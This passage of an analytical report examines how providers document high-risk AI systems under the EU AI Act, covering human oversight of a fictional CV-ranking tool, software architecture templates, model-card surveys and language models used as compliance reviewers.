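Because the candidates in the US experiment were equally qualified, no single choice was wrong, and the discrimination shows up only in the totals. An employer who checked the files one at a time would find nothing to correct, and a recruiter can't be expected to catch the discrimination in real time. This is a good argument for the systemic layer in the template from Gaube and colleagues.

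Medical experiments can count errors directly because the correct diagnosis is known. Bauer cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. This figure is a share of their errors and doesn't measure how often they accepted a wrong answer from the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. It also describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen on decisions about defendants awaiting trial. An algorithmic risk score did not make participants more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

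### From the laboratory to daily work

The CV company can't use any of these results as the correction rate in its dossier. People in both hiring experiments saw every candidate, but version 2.3 hides most rejected applicants from the recruiter. Human oversight of version 2.3 could therefore be worse than the experiments suggest, even if the recruiter is more careful than the participants were.

Errors are also rarer in ordinary work. Half of each participant's scenarios in the US experiment contained biased advice, whereas in the worked example one rejection in 75 is wrong, and the recruiter has to keep checking for errors for months. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are bad at monitoring passively for long periods, and that relying on AI can erode the skills they need to oversee it. An experiment with 12 pairs of applicants can't measure either effect.

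Other differences favour real recruiters, who know the job and can phone an applicant or ask a colleague. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, studied how people and automated systems work together in lending and found human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. This finding is evidence that people contribute something, but it doesn't show how many errors they catch.

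The European researchers interviewed 13 of their participants, who found the experiment relevant to their work but questioned the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the AI's advice. They believed they could judge individual cases better than the AI, but complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Employers have the same problem, since they rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have done. The interviewees also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. An experiment without an employer could therefore overstate how independently people make decisions at work.

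### Checklist or experiment

Langer and colleagues describe a range of methods an auditor could use to test whether human oversight is effective, from a checklist to empirical testing. Their workshop paper preceded a book chapter on the same problem, *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2026).

A checklist turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick, such as whether there is a stop button, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether someone has told her about automation bias. The method costs little, and a small company can find out in advance what it has to do. Two auditors are also likely to reach the same answer. Some failures need no experiment. If a recruiter can't open rejected CVs, an auditor can establish that in five minutes, and statistics on her attentiveness wouldn't change the conclusion. Langer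 and colleagues note that without concrete standards, small firms may hesitate to use AI at all, while almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

The reason to test oversight empirically is that people can satisfy every item on a checklist and still fail to catch errors. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals using a generic model had been warned that it could lead them to discriminate, so an auditor could have ticked the item on awareness, but the model still changed their choices. Testing can also show which measures work, such as the association test in the US experiment, whereas useful and useless training both satisfy a checklist.

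But designing good tests takes expertise, and the results may not transfer to other settings. A catch rate from a hospital with three experienced recruiters is weak evidence about a supermarket chain where store managers do the hiring. Langer and colleagues also ask how often a provider should repeat the tests, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Tests of fairness may lack an agreed right answer, because definitions of fairness conflict.

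They suggest combining the methods, using empirical tests where a checklist doesn't give a clear result. This need not be much work for the CV company. The test of 50 CVs takes recruiters a little over three hours, and the career-gap pairs already supply 24 known wrongful rejections. Someone must write the other 26 and remove all 50 before interviews begin. The result is imprecise but still much better evidence than a training certificate. The true correction rate could be anywhere from 46% to 72%, and narrowing that to five points either side would take about 370 CVs.

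Article 14 sets no minimum correction rate, and the standards that might supply one were still in development when Langer and colleagues wrote. They warn that without a minimum, a provider can justify almost any design afterwards. The company can still set its own limit before the test and explain it in the dossier. The limit should apply to the errors that remain after review, because a target for the correction rate leaves out the applicants whom recruiters never review. If the company decided to tolerate no more than 100 wrongful rejections among 20,000 applicants, its 25% review would fail even if the recruiters corrected every error they saw.

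## Why inherited software templates leave these sections out

Suppose the CV company's engineers had been documenting their software since long before anyone there read Annex IV. They would probably build the dossier from those documents, which would have no heading for a recruiter's authority to overrule a score and no good place for the career-gap record. arc42 and C4, two of the best-known templates for describing software, have these same gaps.

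### Templates for predictable software

arc42 is a free template for describing a system's architecture, meaning its parts and how they fit together. Teams have used it since 2005 and can adapt it to their needs. Its twelve sections cover goals, constraints, context, solution strategy, building blocks, behaviour at runtime, deployment, recurring concepts, major decisions, quality requirements, risks and technical debt, and a glossary. *Technical debt* is work a team has put off, such as a shortcut in the code that someone will have to redo. In the CV company's copy, the name filter would be a building block, the connection to the host's model an external interface, and the choice of model a decision.

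Brown's *The C4 model for visualising software architecture* describes a set of diagrams at four levels of detail: the system and its surroundings, its containers (applications and data stores), the components inside each container, and the code. Supporting diagrams show neighbouring systems, how the parts interact and where they run. For version 2.3, the top-level diagram would show the recruiter, the CV system and the host's model. The next would add the web application and the index. The threshold of 60 is a setting, so it would probably not appear in any of the diagrams.

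Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) argue in *RAD-AI* that both templates treat every part of a system as deterministic code with a stable interface. The name filter fits that description if it uses fixed rules. It then treats the same CV the same way until an engineer edits the rules, and the edit leaves a record that can prompt someone to update the documents.

The hosted model doesn't fit a software template, because its scores vary between runs and the host can replace it without anyone at the company changing the code. The index also changes whenever an employer adds a job description. An architecture document can therefore become wrong without any code change to alert its maintainer.

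### Scoring the templates against Annex IV

Larsen and Moghaddam wrote extended versions of both templates, divided the contents of Annex IV into ten categories, and recruited six experienced software-architecture practitioners to score all four templates on each category. A template got 0 if no section covered the category, 1 if a section existed but lacked detail specific to AI, and 2 if it had a dedicated section or document. In the table below, the rows for single categories give the most common score, and the last row gives the average total.

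| Category | arc42 | C4 | Extended arc42 | Extended C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and management | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Human oversight | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Changes over the system's life | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 20 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 18.5 | 14.6 |

arc42 covers failure modes only weakly, C4 does not cover them at all, and neither covers human oversight. This is hardly a criticism of C4, which is meant for diagramming a system's structure. The gaps in arc42 matter more because teams use it as their main written description of a system.

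None of the ten categories covers whether the documentation matches the deployed version. The closest is changes over the system's life, for which both original templates got partial credit. A team could get full credit there with a careful history of releases and still have no evidence of which release an employer is using.

The extended arc42 keeps the original sections and makes eight additions:

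- **AI boundaries:** where unpredictable output enters the system, how reliable it should be, how often the model changes and what happens if it fails
- **Model registry:** each model's version, training data, settings, test results, owner and date of last retraining
- **Data pipeline:** the path from data collection to use, with a check at each stage
- **Responsible AI:** a grid of AI components against fairness, explainability, human oversight, privacy and safety
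- **AI decisions:** the alternatives considered, the dataset, known biases and when to retrain
- **Quality scenarios:** how the system should respond to events such as a shift in its input data, and how quickly
- **AI debt:** postponed work specific to machine learning, with its severity, owner and status
- **Operations:** monitoring, retraining, deployment and rollback, in a new section of their own.

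The full mark for human oversight is based largely on one column of the responsible-AI grid. Each cell lists a method or measure, an acceptable limit, how often to check it and who is responsible. The CV company could write that recruiters review 25% of rejections and must correct at least 60% of the errors they see, and that the head of ranking checks this monthly. This summary is useful, but it leaves out what the recruiter sees, how many minutes she has for each CV and whether she can overrule the software without approval.

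The career-gap failure fits the debt register poorly. The register has categories such as "hidden feedback loop" and "pipeline debt", and its severity ratings measure how much of the system a problem affects. It has no field for the trigger, the people harmed or the measured failure rate. A quality scenario would suit the failure better because it links an event to a response. For example, if the monthly comparison shows a difference of more than 3 percentage points, recruiters must read every rejected CV with a career gap within two days.

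The model registry would be the most useful addition for tracking versions, but the CV company probably couldn't fill in the entries on training data and retraining, because only the host can supply that information. The registry also has no field for the system prompt. Larsen and Moghaddam designed their additions for conventional machine learning and left prompt versions, retrieval and guardrails for future work. The prompt rewritten in July 2028 would therefore be as easy to miss in the extended template as in the original.

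### How far to trust the scores

Only six raters scored the templates, though they mostly agreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.68 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some scores are still hard to explain. For example, arc42 got 0 for performance metrics even though it has a section on quality requirements, while C4, which consists of diagrams, got 1.

A bigger problem, which Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge, is that they used the same gap analysis to design the extensions and to evaluate them. A template designed to cover a list of missing subjects is almost certain to score well when checked against that list. The low scores for the original templates are more informative, because arc42 and C4 were not written with this test in mind.

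The practitioners also scored templates rather than finished documents. Larsen and Moghaddam plan a study in which 10 to 15 architects document real systems. This would show whether people fill in the new sections and how long it takes.

One paper compared the original software templates with extended versions on two real platforms, Uber's Michelangelo and Netflix's Metaflow, using public descriptions. It listed ten concerns specific to AI, such as model versions and the detection of shifts in data. For each platform, the original templates captured none fully and two partly, while the extended ones captured eight fully and two partly. The originals partly captured data pipelines on both platforms, plus technical debt at Uber and the origin of data at Netflix. The paper calls the gaps identical, though only the totals are, and concludes that the fault lies in the templates. That conclusion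 is still plausible, but the list of concerns has no separate entry for human oversight or failure modes, so the comparison provides little evidence about either.

### Possible causes

The study gives good evidence that the sections are missing. It says much less about why.

The use of inherited software templates comes closest to explaining why documentation leaves out model versions. Models and ordinary software often have separate release cycles, and a template organised around code has no natural place for the model's. Uber's platform, for example, could deploy a model automatically once its average error fell to a set level. Larsen and Moghaddam found that a standard architecture document shows that whole process as a static block.

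Splitting responsibility for a system among several parties probably makes the problem worse, although the scoring did not test this. In version 2.3, the host controls the model, the company's engineers control the prompt, and an employer may control the threshold. Interviews in *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offer some support. Three participants were unsure what they had to document, since they might be unable to describe work they weren't responsible for. Java Forum Stuttgart's *From Black Box to Architecture* (2026), the abstract of a talk on using arc42 for AI, also lists missing ownership among recurring problems in real projects.

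The most likely reason for the zeros on human oversight is that software templates describe software, while oversight is a matter of organisation. arc42 defines its building blocks as abstractions of source code. *Visualize Your Software Architecture With The C4 Model* (milanjovanovic.tech) describes a "person" in C4 as an end user, so the recruiter would appear as someone who uses the system, and the diagram would not show whether she may overrule it. This explanation is an inference from the templates' wording, and it has limits, because arc42 has sections for stakeholders and organisational constraints where a team could describe oversight if it thought to. Diagrams can also include people's decisions. Punzi and colleagues draw the final decision by human resources staff as the fifth stage of their recruitment pipeline, after the software has produced the shortlist.

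A survey of documentation schemes designed for AI suggests that the assumption of predictable code can't be the whole explanation. *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, compares twelve such schemes with the AI Act and gives credit even for partial coverage. Six describe only datasets, so they wouldn't be expected to cover oversight. The other six describe models or whole systems. All six cover risks and four record a version history, but only FactSheets, a form for suppliers of AI services, covers human oversight. It is also the only one that covers changes over a system's life. The other five omit oversight even though their designers knew that models behave unpredictably.

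Failure modes may be missing for a different reason. Software teams tend to treat a failure as a bug to fix. arc42's *Risks and Technical Debt* describes a prioritised list of risks and debts, with suggested measures, for readers such as project managers. One completed example, from a tool called docToolchain, separates risks, defined as uncertain future events, from debts, which are known compromises in the code. The career-gap failure fits neither category, because it has already happened and no engineer chose it as a compromise. It is a lasting property of how the model responds to certain CVs, and the company may have to manage it for years without being able to remove it.

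The risks in these documents are often risks to the project. In the template prepared for NFDI4Earth, a high-priority risk is one that could "break the whole project", and the risk list is still empty. The document for another application, biking2, reports no known risk in the architecture, then describes how an unexpected shutdown could damage the database. These are only three examples, and the link between this focus on project risks and the partial score for arc42 is again an inference. Software documentation doesn't have to be limited in this way, since medical-device makers have to analyse hazards to patients.

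Documentation written for software users and developers may contain little of what a regulator needs. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) ran a program that searches a project's documentation for 44 facts relevant to its risk level under the AI Act. For an open-source CV-ranking tool, the program read three files and left 38 of the 44 facts unknown. Not all 38 gaps are faults in the documents, since some concern practices the Act prohibits, which a hiring tool's developers would have little reason to mention. The program may also have missed facts that were in the files, because the experts who checked its results rated only the facts it proposed. Still, the developers had written for people who wanted to install or modify the tool, and an auditor would have had to ask them for most of the missing facts.

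### What templates made for AI provide

Several groups have written new templates instead of extending old ones. TechOps, from Lucaj and colleagues, has separate documents for data, models and applications. AI Cards, from Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024), is a nine-section summary that also has a machine-readable version. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025), a testing and certification company, wrote a twelve-section template and coordinated it with the Austrian regulator's AI service desk.

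| Template | Failure modes | Human oversight | Versions | How tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechOps | Risks with likelihood and severity; incidents; model weaknesses | Ways to override; user training; limitations | A fixed edition for each point in time | Three worked examples; interviews with 15 people |
| AI Cards | Summary of likelihood, severity and remaining risk | How far users and affected people control the output | System and component versions; planned changes | One worked example; survey of 23 people |
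| TÜV Austria | Known and foreseeable risks; plans for handling failures | The abilities listed in Article 14 | Version number; software versions; past and planned changes; rollback | No test reported |

TechOps offers the best example of a documented failure. Its sample model document describes a model that extracts a person's outline from photographs so that an online shop can recommend clothing sizes. The model performs about equally well across genders and skin tones but measurably worse for some body shapes. The error is smaller than that of a trained person with a tape measure. However, small errors can grow as they pass through the rest of the system, so Lucaj and colleagues advise developers who use the model to test the complete product as well. The CV company would benefit from a similar warning from its host.

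AI Cards gives less detail because Golpayegani and colleagues wanted a summary that a provider could share without revealing confidential information. Their example is a system that watches students during online exams. The developers' risk assessment found more false alarms for students who wear glasses, but the visual card shows only an overview of the risks, while the machine-readable version can hold the details. Some survey respondents suggested adding the system's limitations and its tests, bugs and issues, which are much of what an auditor would look for.

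TÜV Austria's section on risks largely follows the wording of Article 9, so it does not require a trigger or a failure rate. Its section on performance partly makes up for this by including confidence intervals where applicable.

Unlike the other two, AI Cards covers the people affected by the system as well as its users, and records whether each group knows about the AI and whether it can opt out of, challenge, correct or reverse the output. A card for version 2.3 would show that a recruiter can reverse a score and an applicant can't. But Golpayegani and colleagues exclude organisational processes, so the card has no place for the recruiter's workload or her manager's bonus scheme.

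TÜV Austria puts oversight under "Technical Details", between product photographs and test data, so an engineer will probably write it, but its opening section does name the people accountable for handling failures and managing updates. TechOps covers override mechanisms and training. None of the three describes a field for how long an overseer has per case, or for a test of whether she catches errors.

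The most useful rule for versions comes from TechOps, in which Lucaj and colleagues treat each edition of a document as fixed once it describes the system at a given time, so that someone can later reconstruct past results. Keeping separate documents for the application and the model also limits the work after a change. When the company rewrites its prompt, it updates only the application document.

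AI Cards lists each component with its version and a link to its documentation. The card is machine-readable, so an authority could in principle search a collection of cards for every hiring system using a particular snapshot. *AIDOC-AP*, a newer machine-readable format based on Annex IV, could serve a similar purpose, but its developers have tried it on only one real use case. None of these formats establishes which version is running.

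These templates have had only modest testing. Lucaj and colleagues interviewed mostly researchers and developers, plus two legal academics, and used their comments to improve the templates. Golpayegani and colleagues surveyed students on a university data-governance course, some of whom held senior jobs, and obtained a usability score of 66.3 out of 100. Nobody asked an auditor to use a completed template to judge a real system, which is the purpose of a dossier.

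### Extend the old template or start again

The best argument for extending arc42 is that engineers already use it. Their existing documents stay valid, and they can add one section at a time. Annex IV also requires an explanation of how a system's software components fit together, which arc42 was designed to provide. A new template would require engineers to describe the same architecture twice, and one description would probably fall out of date.

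Eight of the 15 people who tried TechOps worried about duplicating information across its documents, and seven thought its breadth could overwhelm someone responsible for a single task. Lucaj and colleagues responded by colour-coding the entries that an application document should take from the other two documents. Participants also said that developers would mainly record what their tools could generate automatically while they worked. That would work for version numbers and test results, but no tool can generate a description of whether a recruiter feels free to disagree with the software.

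But a team that extends arc42 also keeps the template's readers and habits. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest adopting their additions in three stages, starting with AI boundaries and the model registry. The debt register comes in the last stage, and the responsible-AI grid, which contains human oversight, isn't in any of them. They advise companies that face the Annex IV deadline to choose additions according to their legal duties, but a team that followed the general order could finish all three stages without documenting human oversight.

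A new template based on the law makes that omission harder because it gives oversight its own heading. Developers may still leave the section blank, as many do with the limitations section of a model card. A small company may also lack the staff to maintain a separate set of documents. Młodawski and Wolniak, in *Lightweight AI Governance (LAIG) Framework for SMEs*, cite a European Commission estimate that a firm of 50 people could spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one AI system.

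Młodawski and Wolniak propose a compromise, based partly on interviews with five Polish start-ups. The company writes new documents that follow Annex IV but keeps them in the same version-control system as its code. A language model may draft the text and mark low-confidence passages, which a person must check and approve. If a required section is empty or a marked passage remains unchecked, the software blocks the next release. An author can skip an item only by giving a reason.

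This would help the CV company with its own changes. If the prompt were stored with the code, an engineer could not release a new one without going through the documentation checklist. But the software can only detect missing sections, so it would not catch errors in a completed section or a change of model by the host. Młodawski and Wolniak say that the method suits low- and moderate-risk systems best and may not be enough for recruitment screening. Their main example is an imaginary lender that produces a 17-page dossier, so the satisfaction they report among its developers isn't evidence that the method works.

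None of this research compares an extended template with a new one on the same system, so the choice depends on who has to write each part. The CV company could reasonably keep arc42 for the architecture and add a registry that covers prompts, index contents and thresholds as well as models. The failure records and the oversight record should be separate documents, because the people who know what belongs in them include recruiters and managers who may never open an architecture file. If each record lists its configuration, as the career-gap record does, then after a prompt change the company can search for every failure record and oversight test that still refers to the old prompt.

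## What reviews of existing documents found

Hardly any dossiers for real high-risk systems are public, so it is hard to tell how well providers write them. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AIReg-Bench* that confidentiality or legal privilege may be the reason. The law is also new, and the duty to write a dossier does not apply yet.

Most researchers have therefore studied model cards, usually on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers write these cards for people deciding whether to download a model, and a card that omits the model's faults doesn't breach Annex IV. Even so, cards show what developers write about weaknesses when a template has a heading for them but nobody enforces the template.

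Many developers write very little documentation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a census of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that 67% had a model card. The median card was 238 words long, about the length of the career-gap record for version 2.3, which covers a single failure.

### How many cards describe limitations

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models that sort text into positive, negative and neutral. Four annotators compared each card with the 39 elements of Hugging Face's template and rated the information for each element as full, partial or absent by majority vote. They found that 99% of the cards gave no information on out-of-scope uses and 96% gave none on bias, risks and limitations.

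The scoring was fairly generous. Information in the wrong section, or in a paper the card linked to, still counted as "partial", so the 96% doesn't come from missing headings alone. The sample is a bigger problem. Kadasi and colleagues started with 1,207 models, and the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of all downloads. The other 400 models in the sample therefore had almost no users. The 96% reflects what a typical developer writes, but people who download a model mostly see the cards of the top 100. Those cards are probably better, since more popular models tended to have more complete cards, with a correlation of about 0.62 between completeness and download rank.

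Other surveys found limitations and related subjects much more often. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) marked each subject as detailed, merely mentioned or absent in 100 cards for many types of model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched for safety-related keywords in the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models of any kind. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what makes models popular, checked 18 popular cards for keywords. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) checked which fields of a standard inventory had content for 97,940 models.

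| Survey | Sample | What counted | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment models | Any information on bias, risks and limitations | 4% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | The same 500 | Any information on out-of-scope use | 1% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 varied models | At least a mention of out-of-scope use | About 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models | Safety-specific content | 75% |
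| Wu and colleagues | 18 popular models | Keywords for intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |
| *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* | 97,940 models | Content in the field for technical limitations | 17% |

Two of these figures need particular caution. The 67% is 12 of 18 cards, so the true share among popular cards could be from about 44% to 84%, and Wu and colleagues warn against treating so small a sample as a full account. The study of 97,940 models reports that none had content in the field for intended use. Other surveys found many cards that describe intended use, so the extraction probably missed some text. Text is easy to miss because section names vary. Mamirov and colleagues found usage information under 97 headings in just 100 cards.

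### Why the figures differ

If a card's only relevant sentence were "This model may reproduce biases in its training data", Kadasi and colleagues would presumably mark it as at least partial information, Mamirov and colleagues as a mention, and a keyword search would find the word "biases". The coding rules therefore can't explain most of the gap between 4% and 75%. The difference between the samples is a better explanation. Chae and colleagues studied the most-downloaded models on the whole site, many of them from companies such as Meta and Google that have their own documentation practices, whereas most of the 500 sentiment models are hardly ever downloaded.

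Sampling probably also explains why reviews disagree about whether more popular models are better documented. Kadasi and colleagues found that they are, and Wu and colleagues found that they have longer cards, with medians of 451 to 483 words for popular models and about 235 for unpopular ones. Chae and colleagues found no relationship between downloads and the depth of safety documentation, but all their models were among the 500 most popular on a site with more than 2 million, so their sample included no unpopular models. Within that sample, the developer's identity mattered more than downloads.

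The coding rules affect what a figure of 75% means. Chae and colleagues note that many safety sections contain only a general disclaimer, such as that the model may generate harmful content. These sections omit how the developer tested the model, which failures occurred and what conditions made them worse. Mamirov and colleagues found that cards often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. An auditor who wanted each limitation's trigger, affected group and measured rate would reject most of these entries, including many counted as present in the surveys.

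Most of these surveys also don't check whether a card is accurate. Kadasi and colleagues tried to, and concluded that about 88% of model authors who reported scores had overstated them. But few cards identified the test data, so the researchers compared each reported score with the model's score on other datasets from similar fields. Because models often do worse on unfamiliar data, the result is weak evidence that model authors exaggerated, though it is good evidence that a score on a card may not hold for a new use.

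### A heading is not enough

Hugging Face's template has headings for out-of-scope use and for bias, risks and limitations, and marks neither as optional. Almost all the developers in the sentiment survey still wrote nothing under them. Adding a heading to a template therefore doesn't ensure that anyone will write the section. The high scores for the extended version of arc42 don't show that developers would fill it in, because the practitioners scored an empty template.

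Developers documented training more often than limitations. About 41% of the sentiment cards gave at least some information on hyperparameters (the settings for training) and 32% on training data, compared with 4% for limitations. This is likely because limitations take more effort to document. Developers have to choose the training settings anyway, but to describe a limitation someone has to think of a possible failure, design a test and publish an unflattering result.

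Omissions should be rarer in dossiers, because the AI Act makes dossiers mandatory and allows fines. But providers could respond to the threat of a fine by filling sections with general disclaimers instead of leaving them blank. A provider has to assign each section to someone who knows the answer, and an auditor has to reject text that would fit any product.

The surveys provide much less evidence about human oversight and versions because the forms they used barely cover either. None of the template's 39 elements is for human oversight or a version number. Mamirov and colleagues' scoring scheme, though based partly on Annex IV, has no entry for human oversight and gives the model's version and version history a combined 3 points out of 100.

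Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, came closest to examining oversight. They compared ten cards with 43 ethical requirements drawn largely from published guidelines. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to trending models. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results. None explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time, which the guidelines say should involve human oversight and criteria for retraining. Ordinary cards are unlikely to do better. But the developer of a general model can't describe a recruiter's working conditions, so the provider of the finished product has to fill part of this gap.

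### One system with better forms

A case study in *Governance-as-Code* (2026) is closer to an audit of a dossier. It is about a chatbot that answered 12,000 questions a day for regulated advisory services. The chatbot's owners documented it with FactSheets, the form that covers both human oversight and changes over a system's life, and audited it by hand every quarter.

The documentation still had gaps in all three areas. The risk register listed 14 risks, but none covered the system's ability to reason through regulations in several steps, which appeared only after fine-tuning. Staff delivered all 12,000 of the day's answers without checking them first, then reviewed a sample of 50. Even if the reviewers had caught every error in that sample, more than 99% of the day's errors would have remained. The team changed its prompt template three times in eight weeks. Version control recorded each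 edit, but none led to a compliance review.

This evidence comes from one system, and *Governance-as-Code* proposes automated checks as an alternative to manual audits, so its authors had a reason to look for failures in manual ones. The prompt edits are still a realistic warning for the CV company, whose dossier could go out of date even if its engineers kept a perfect history of the prompt.

### Legal experts and invented dossiers

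Because real dossiers were unavailable, Marino and colleagues created 120 excerpts with a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The model generated fictional high-risk systems for eight uses, including recruitment and dismissal. It then wrote instructions for how each system would comply with or breach one article of the AI Act, followed by the excerpt itself. The articles covered risk management, data, logging, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers aimed for compliance in a third of the excerpts and a breach in the rest.

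Six people with legal training, two of them qualified lawyers, rated the excerpts. Each excerpt had three raters, who scored its probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how plausible it was that a large European company had written it, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

To measure agreement, Marino and colleagues used *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares how much raters disagree about the same excerpt with how much they would disagree if the scores were random:

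alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance, the raters scored 0.651, meaning they disagreed about 35% as much as they would by chance. Marino and colleagues consider this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. In the most extreme case, an excerpt on risk management for credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5.

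Much of the disagreement came from two raters, one consistently harsh and one consistently generous. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786, but the researchers kept their scores to avoid choosing raters after seeing the results. Auditors could vary in the same way, so a provider's dossier might pass with one and fail with another even if both noticed the same things.

The raters were also fairly lenient about the planted faults. Of the 360 scores, 240 were for excerpts steered towards a breach, but only 141 of the 360 were 1 or 2, so at least 99 of the 240 (41%) were 3 or higher. Some of the faults may have been too mild to count as breaches, because the team deliberately avoided obvious ones. Still, the scores are some evidence that a well-written section can make a real weakness look acceptable.

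One excerpt discloses that a traffic-warning system learned mainly from data on wealthy city centres. Outlying areas had about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system's risk scores there were 17% lower on average. The three raters gave the excerpt 2, 3 and 3. One complained that it didn't report what the corrective measures had achieved, and another objected that the only measure in effect was to inform deployers. The CV company's career-gap record has the same weakness, because its main control is an instruction in the manual.

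### Recurring faults in oversight sections

Marino and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarise the raters' comments on each article. For human oversight, the main faults were:

- no built-in controls, such as a stop button
- too little clear information about risks for the people using the system
- safety duties left to the user, with the excuse that this kept the product simple.

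According to related comments on other articles, the risk management sections often left continuing monitoring to the user and overlooked vulnerable groups. The logging sections often left out the intermediate steps of a decision, for stated reasons of performance or privacy, which would make it harder for an overseer to work out why a score was wrong.

None of this shows how common such faults are in real dossiers. The researchers made two thirds of the excerpts faulty, and GPT-4.1 mini determined what most of the faults were. If it had generated untrained overseers more often, that fault would probably be at the top of the list. The list is more useful as a set of objections that legally trained readers are likely to raise. The CV company could check, for example, whether its oversight section relies on telling recruiters to be careful when the software could show them the rejected CVs.

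### Three lawyers and two real programs

In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) combined IBM's human-written tutorials for open-source tools into draft dossiers for two prototypes, one that approves credit and one that predicts medical costs. They then checked the drafts against 65 questions based on Annex IV and the articles on risk management, transparency and human oversight in the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The final text of the Act would add six more questions.

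Each draft lacked about half the required information. IBM wrote the tutorials to teach programmers about fairness and explanation methods, so they understandably didn't cover human oversight, risk management or standards. Even good developer documentation can lack much of what a dossier requires.

The team filled many of the gaps, which roughly doubled the drafts to 21 and about 19 pages, and gave the results to three legal experts, one of whom later became a co-author. A majority of the experts answered yes to 61 of the 65 questions for the credit system and 53 for the medical one. These figures describe the revised documents and don't measure the quality of the original tutorials.

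The experts disagreed on 14 questions about the credit system and 21 about the medical one, mostly over how much detail was enough. The medical document said that "a dedicated team of data scientists" had developed the system, without naming anyone. One expert accepted this as identifying the people responsible, but most did not. The experts also disagreed about whether a link to separate installation and user instructions was sufficient. The CV company can easily avoid both disputes by giving names and attaching copies of linked documents. The copies will also stay the same if a linked page changes after the audit.

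The agreement statistics need careful interpretation. The two experts who agreed least still gave the same answer to 71% of the questions for one system and 86% for the other, but their Cohen's kappa scores, which allow for chance agreement, were only 0.15 and 0.25. Most answers were yes, and two people who say yes nearly all the time will often agree by chance.

Sovrano and colleagues found that the experts agreed more often where the documents explained a point in greater detail. However, a detailed description does not prove that what it describes exists. The text added for the credit system described several layers of human oversight, but the system was a prototype that the researchers had assembled themselves, with no loan officers whose work an auditor could observe. Someone reading only the dossier could not have told that the oversight was not in operation.

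### Language models as reviewers

Annex IV is long and legal experts are expensive, so providers and auditors may want to use a language model for a first review of a dossier. Sovrano and colleagues tested this with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from June 2023. GPT-3.5 rated both initial drafts fully compliant. When asked whether a draft assessed the human oversight measures, it described the measures as comprehensive, although the draft had no section assessing them.

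GPT-4 did better on the initial drafts, with about 70% of its answers correct. DoXpert got the best results, 82% and 83%. This tool finds the paragraphs most relevant to a question and has GPT-4 answer only from those. On the repaired documents, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake and was too strict. It agreed with the majority of experts on only about half the questions, and always wrongly answered that the file contained no copy of the EU declaration of conformity.

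DoXpert agreed with the majority of the experts on 85% and 97% of the questions about the two systems' repaired documents. But the experts had said yes so often that a program answering yes to every question would have scored 82% and 94%, which is two questions fewer out of 65 for each system.

The excerpts from Marino and colleagues are a better test because many contain faults. Ten models read the same excerpts as the legal raters and scored them from 1 to 5. The table shows five of the models. The kappa in this test gives partial credit for near misses, and the last column shows how far each model's scores were, on average, above or below the median expert score.

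| Model | Agreement with experts (weighted kappa) | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 | 0.83 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | +0.46 |
| o3 mini | 0.62 | +0.74 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. But o3 mini was more generous than the experts on 54% of the excerpts and stricter on fewer than 2%. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less generous, but its scores matched the experts' less well on every other measure, so an auditor can't fix a lenient model just by asking it to be strict.

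These results date from September 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models. The excerpts were also short, and each was written by a language model about a single article. A reviewer of a real dossier may have to notice that the oversight plan on page 12 contradicts a test report on page 140. Marino and colleagues add that providers could learn to write whatever a model reviewer rates highly.

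### Newer tests

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues used newer models in November 2026. Their tool, TERE4AI, is the program that found so few of the relevant facts in a CV-ranking tool's documentation. It stores the AI Act, including the July 2026 amendments, as a network of linked obligations. It proposes facts about a system from its documentation, each with a supporting quotation, and a person can correct them. Fixed rules then determine the system's risk level, and GPT-6 Astra writes requirements tailored to the system.

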